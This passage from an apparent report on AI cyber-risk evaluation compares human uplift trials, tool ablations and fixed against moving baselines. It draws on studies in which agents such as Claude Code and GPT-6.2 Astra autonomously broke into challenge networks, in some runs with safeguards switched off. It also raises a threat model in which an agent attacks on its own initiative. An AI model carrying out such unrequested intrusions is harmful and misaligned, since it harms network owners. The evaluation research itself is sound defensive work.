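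All three arms need the same time and budget for preparation, or the comparison will repeat the problem in the first and third rows of the *RemoteEvolver* table. The blocked arm will also be imperfect, because nobody can stop an agent from writing code when the task is to write code, so the first figure may understate the function's value. The second figure will go out of date sooner, because each new model may be better at finding or building a replacement.

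## When no human does the task

A human uplift trial measures what a model adds to a person. If the model could have done the whole task alone, the result depends largely on how well the participants used it, and a dangerous model may show little uplift. This problem differs from the one in tool ablations, where an agent can make a missing tool look unimportant by rebuilding it.

### RAND's retest with Claude Code

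In RAND's hacking trial, participants had eight hours and used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots, yet almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

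Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that novices and fairly technical people could not manage with a 2025 chatbot. That seems right for undefended targets like the ones in the challenges. It would be a mistake to credit the agent's tools, though, because at least four things changed between the two studies:

- **The model.** Participants in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues used models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the models in the retest.
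- **The harness.** Claude Code keeps a model working through many steps, while a chatbot waits for the next message.
- **Tool access.** The agent could write and run programs itself, whereas participants had to act on the chatbot's advice.
- **The human role.** A person went from doing the task to restarting the agent when it got stuck.

The retest also had no control arm, and one of its models built on progress that another had left. Separating the causes would take several more arms, each changing one thing.

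| Cause to isolate | New arm | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Code running a 2025 model | The retest |
| Harness | The retest's models in another harness with the same tools | The retest |
| Tools | Claude Code with only a shell | The retest |
| Human role | Novices who direct Claude Code as they like | The retest |
| Model, when a person does the work | Novices using a 2026 model as a chatbot | New novices using a 2025 chatbot |

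The first three arms need no participants. At the retest's prices, each would cost tens of dollars at most, even with a few repetitions. All agent arms need the same limits on time and spending, since AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability. The evaluator should also record time and cost, so that the arms can still be compared if they all solve every task.

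The arms with novices cost far more. The evaluator also has to assign people at random, because comparing new volunteers with RAND's participants from 2025 would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of the volunteers' extra year of practice at using AI.

### A competition between people and agents

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues ran some of these comparisons on one set of challenges. They held a 24-hour university contest with 17 new hacking challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 people who took part, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agent harnesses, each running three Claude models that the participants could use too.

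The best agent scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Its attempts at all 17 challenges cost about $95. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security company's own agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
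| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the success rate ranged from 18% to 71% depending on the harness. Sonnet solved nine more challenges with the company's agent than with the Cybench harness, but Haiku solved only two more, so the better harness helped the stronger model much more. If the same holds for RAND's challenges, an arm with an old model in Claude Code might fail because the model can't exploit the harness, and the evaluator would need a factorial design to tell whether that was the cause.

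Tang and colleagues attribute much of the harness effect to open-ended tools. The two better harnesses let the agent run ordinary commands and install what it needed, while the other two offered custom tools or a fixed set. But the harnesses also differed in their planning methods, and nobody tested a harness with only its tools removed. The models also had different spending limits.

The participants often limited how well the assistant performed. Many gave it an entire challenge with little context, and some of the weakest teams repeated the request, hoping for a better answer. Agents that wrote their own prompts avoided this problem. The study had no randomized group without AI, so it can't estimate human uplift, but it shows that a model can do worse when a person uses it than when it runs in a good harness. Zhang and colleagues found the same in biology.

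A skilled person could still help. The developers of the best agent guided it through another attempt at the five challenges it had failed, giving occasional hints and practical help, such as supplying a file it couldn't download. Together they solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points and put the agent ahead of every team. There was no control in which the agent tried the same five challenges again unaided. It had already had up to three tries at each, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain, but the helpers knew the agent well and could see where it had gone wrong.

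### A network that was meant to last

At the start of 2026, long attacks still seemed to need people. The news site TechInformed quoted the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help. By December, AISI had published a result that made this finding out of date.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's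 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The agents worked without human help or the internet, and they built or repaired their own tools. An evaluator who had removed a tool from this network might have measured only how long the agents took to write another.

The test differed from a real attack in that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The twelve successes were also all on one network, and even there they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because more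 computation, a better harness or a human guide might improve it.

Zero Energy measures absolute capability rather than uplift, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside, which will show how much of the success depended on the accidental head start.

### Three comparisons

Evaluators need different subtractions depending on whether they are worried about people, tools or the agent itself:

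uplift to a person = average result of people with the agent − average result of people without it

tool effect = average result of the agent with the tool − average result of the agent without it

gain over existing means = average result of the agent − average result of the best existing means.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 practice networks for testing the agent with a database of known software flaws. Novices with the internet break into 2 of them, and novices with the agent break into 58. The agent alone breaks into 65 with its database and 62 without it. A team of professionals breaks into 50.

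| Comparison | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the agent against person without | 56 points | Does the agent let people do harm that they couldn't do before? |
| Agent with the database against agent without | 3 points | Would taking the database away limit the agent, whether it is following orders or acting on its own? |
| Agent against the professionals | 15 points | Can an attacker with the agent do more than one who hires experts? |

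A developer who publishes only the 3 points gives a misleading picture of the agent.

The comparison with existing means also has to account for cost. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals, six existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents reported more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. But some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, so the same money buys more than three times as many hours. An agent that is slightly worse per hour can still be more dangerous if an attacker can afford to run it against many more targets.

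The best existing means may be a person, a program or an older agent. But if the fear is that an agent will attack something on its own initiative, the right counterfactual is no attack, because nobody wanted one and so nobody would have hired professionals to carry it out. The evaluator should then subtract zero and count all 65 successes.

### Are novices the right reference group?

Most human uplift trials recruit novices, and one objection is that these are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training can tell good advice from bad and may need help with only one or two steps. A model could therefore become useful to trained people well before it helps beginners, and researchers who wait for beginners to succeed would detect the danger late. The argument for recruiting novices is that there are far more of them, so even a small rise in their success rate could create many new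 attackers.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defend testing people who have some training but aren't experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) In three of the four fields, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. They argue that people with no training can't act on a model's instructions, while experts already have the skill, so including experts would inflate the measured effect.

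Including experts does not seem to inflate the measured effect in a randomized comparison. If both arms contain experts, their existing skill raises both averages and drops out of the difference. Experts who would succeed anyway lower the measured effect because they have little room to improve. Gupta and colleagues have a better reason for leaving experts out, which is that company safety policies mostly focus on whether a model creates new attackers. A trial for a policy about making existing attackers more effective would need to include experts.

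The evidence on who gains more is mixed. On RAND's easiest attack chain, the estimated gain was larger for novices than for technical participants. The pattern was the opposite in a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that elite teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less-skilled teams got weaker results. Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that didn't, without random assignment, so the teams with agents may have been better to begin with. The two findings could also both be true, since experts have little to gain on an easy task but may be the only ones who know how to direct the AI on a hard one.

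Researchers should test skill groups separately instead of choosing one. Because experts vary so much, it makes sense to compare each expert's performance with and without AI on two matched tasks. Half of the group uses AI on the first task, and the other half uses it on the second. No trial can recruit actual attackers, as Paskov and colleagues point out, so every group is a stand-in for them.

The choice of participant group matters less when the agent works autonomously. The prompts in RAND's retest required no expertise, so the relevant population was everyone able to install the software. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees raised the problem that a trial measures how well people use AI today, while a safety decision often depends on how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. Running the agent alone helps because its score doesn't depend on today's users.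 That score is a rough minimum for what a future user could get by leaving the agent to work alone, and a run with an expert guide would show how much higher the score can go.

### Small effects on a dangerous baseline

In the example with 100 networks, the flaw database has only a small effect, so withholding it would probably not prevent many break-ins. The small effect doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the agent breaks into 62 networks without the database.

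The problem is worst for the most capable agents. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so no additional tool could have raised its success rate there. An evaluator who tested ten hacking tools on that network could report that none of them had an effect.

Tool studies often report the difference between arms first. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models on 200 hacking challenges and found that success rates were 9.5 percentage points higher on a system with over 100 security tools preinstalled than on an ordinary one. That difference is useful for deciding how to equip an agent, but a safety evaluator also needs the control arm's score, because the same gain can start from a low or a high baseline, as it did for the invented agents Heron and Wren.

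OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk is based on absolute capability instead. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A test for that category needs no control arm, because it only has to establish whether the agent can do this.

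### From an effect to a judgement

A policy based on uplift has to say how much is too much. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, wrote such a rule and applied it to an unreleased model. Their 527 participants planned attacks in realistic scenarios, without carrying anything out, and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study had three groups:

- One group planned on the first day with only an internet search engine, then revised the same plans with the model on a second day.
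- A control group planned on the first day with only the search engine, and then stopped.
- A treatment group planned on the first day with the model, and then stopped.

The design separates two kinds of uplift. **Generative uplift** is the improvement when people use the model to create a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without the model on the first day. **Revisionist uplift** is the improvement when people use the model to refine a plan they already have. The researchers measured it by comparing people's second-day plans with their own first-day plans.

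An effect counts as "material" if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for testing many ratings, and is at least 10% of the rating scale, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The same rating must meet both criteria for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift. Only the radiological field met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

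The measure of revisionist uplift lacks a control arm. People in the revising group had the model on the second day, but they also had four more hours to work on their plans, and nobody spent a second day revising without the model. The difference is therefore

change from day one to day two = effect of the model + effect of the extra time.

Extra time probably improves a plan, and if it does, the study overstates revisionist uplift. Extra time alone can't trigger the rule, because the rule also requires generative uplift. But because the rule requires both, a model could help people greatly with new plans and still pass if it didn't help them revise old ones. In at least one field, the generative and revisionist effects were both significant but in opposite directions.

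An agent evaluator can easily add the missing arm by letting the agent work for an hour without the tool, saving a copy of everything, and continuing from that copy twice, once with the tool and once without. The difference between the two continuations is the tool's revisionist effect. Runs that have the tool from the start give its generative effect.

Whether an ablation passes the numerical rule can depend on how many outcomes it measures. In the earlier 40-task example, the tool added 22.5 percentage points, and McNemar's test gave a probability of 3.5%. That result passes the 5% threshold if there is one outcome. With three outcomes, the usual correction divides the threshold by three, to about 1.7%, and the same result fails. A strict significance test protects a developer from false alarms, but it also makes a real danger easier to miss in a small study. A claim that a tool adds less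 than 10 points should require a confidence interval that lies entirely below 10. The interval in the example runs from about 5 to 40, so it would not support that claim.

For an overall finding of uplift, Gupta and colleagues also require that the model gives expert-level instruction and that experts rate the assisted plans as likely enough to succeed. Requiring all the criteria together is risky for an autonomous agent, because one that succeeds in 90% of attacks would be cleared if existing means succeed in 85%. A high absolute score should be enough to trigger a review, whatever the uplift.

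### When the baseline includes last year's AI

The result of any such rule depends on what the control group may use. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine. According to their comparison of company policies, Meta's baseline is textbooks, the internet and existing AI. A new model could show large uplift by Amazon's standard and almost none by Meta's.

Including existing AI in the baseline makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one model, because attackers can already use the alternatives. But the baseline then rises with every release. Suppose AI agents break into 5% of a set of test networks, and each new generation adds 8 points, so the next four generations break into 13%, 21%, 29% and 37%. Under a rule that flags 10-point gains, every generation passes when the evaluator compares it with the previous one, even though the success rate rises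 by 32 points over the four generations. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Real growth has been much faster than in this example. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If an evaluator always used a model from 4.7 months earlier as the baseline, each test would show a twofold gain. Over two years, those gains would compound to about 34-fold. Later models have outpaced the trend AISI estimated.

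A second control arm that never changes would reveal this growth. In human trials, that arm could be internet access without AI, though this is getting harder to provide. For agents, the evaluator can keep an old open-weight model (one that anybody can download), along with its harness and tasks, and rerun it whenever a new model comes out. Comparing new models with this fixed baseline measures the combined progress of all the releases since then, while the moving baseline measures only what one release adds. The moving baseline may be enough for a company, but a government deciding how well hospitals and power stations must protect themselves needs the fixed one.

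The moving baseline also rises quickly. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. Once they exist, a new agent that breaks into every test network could show no uplift over the best free alternative.
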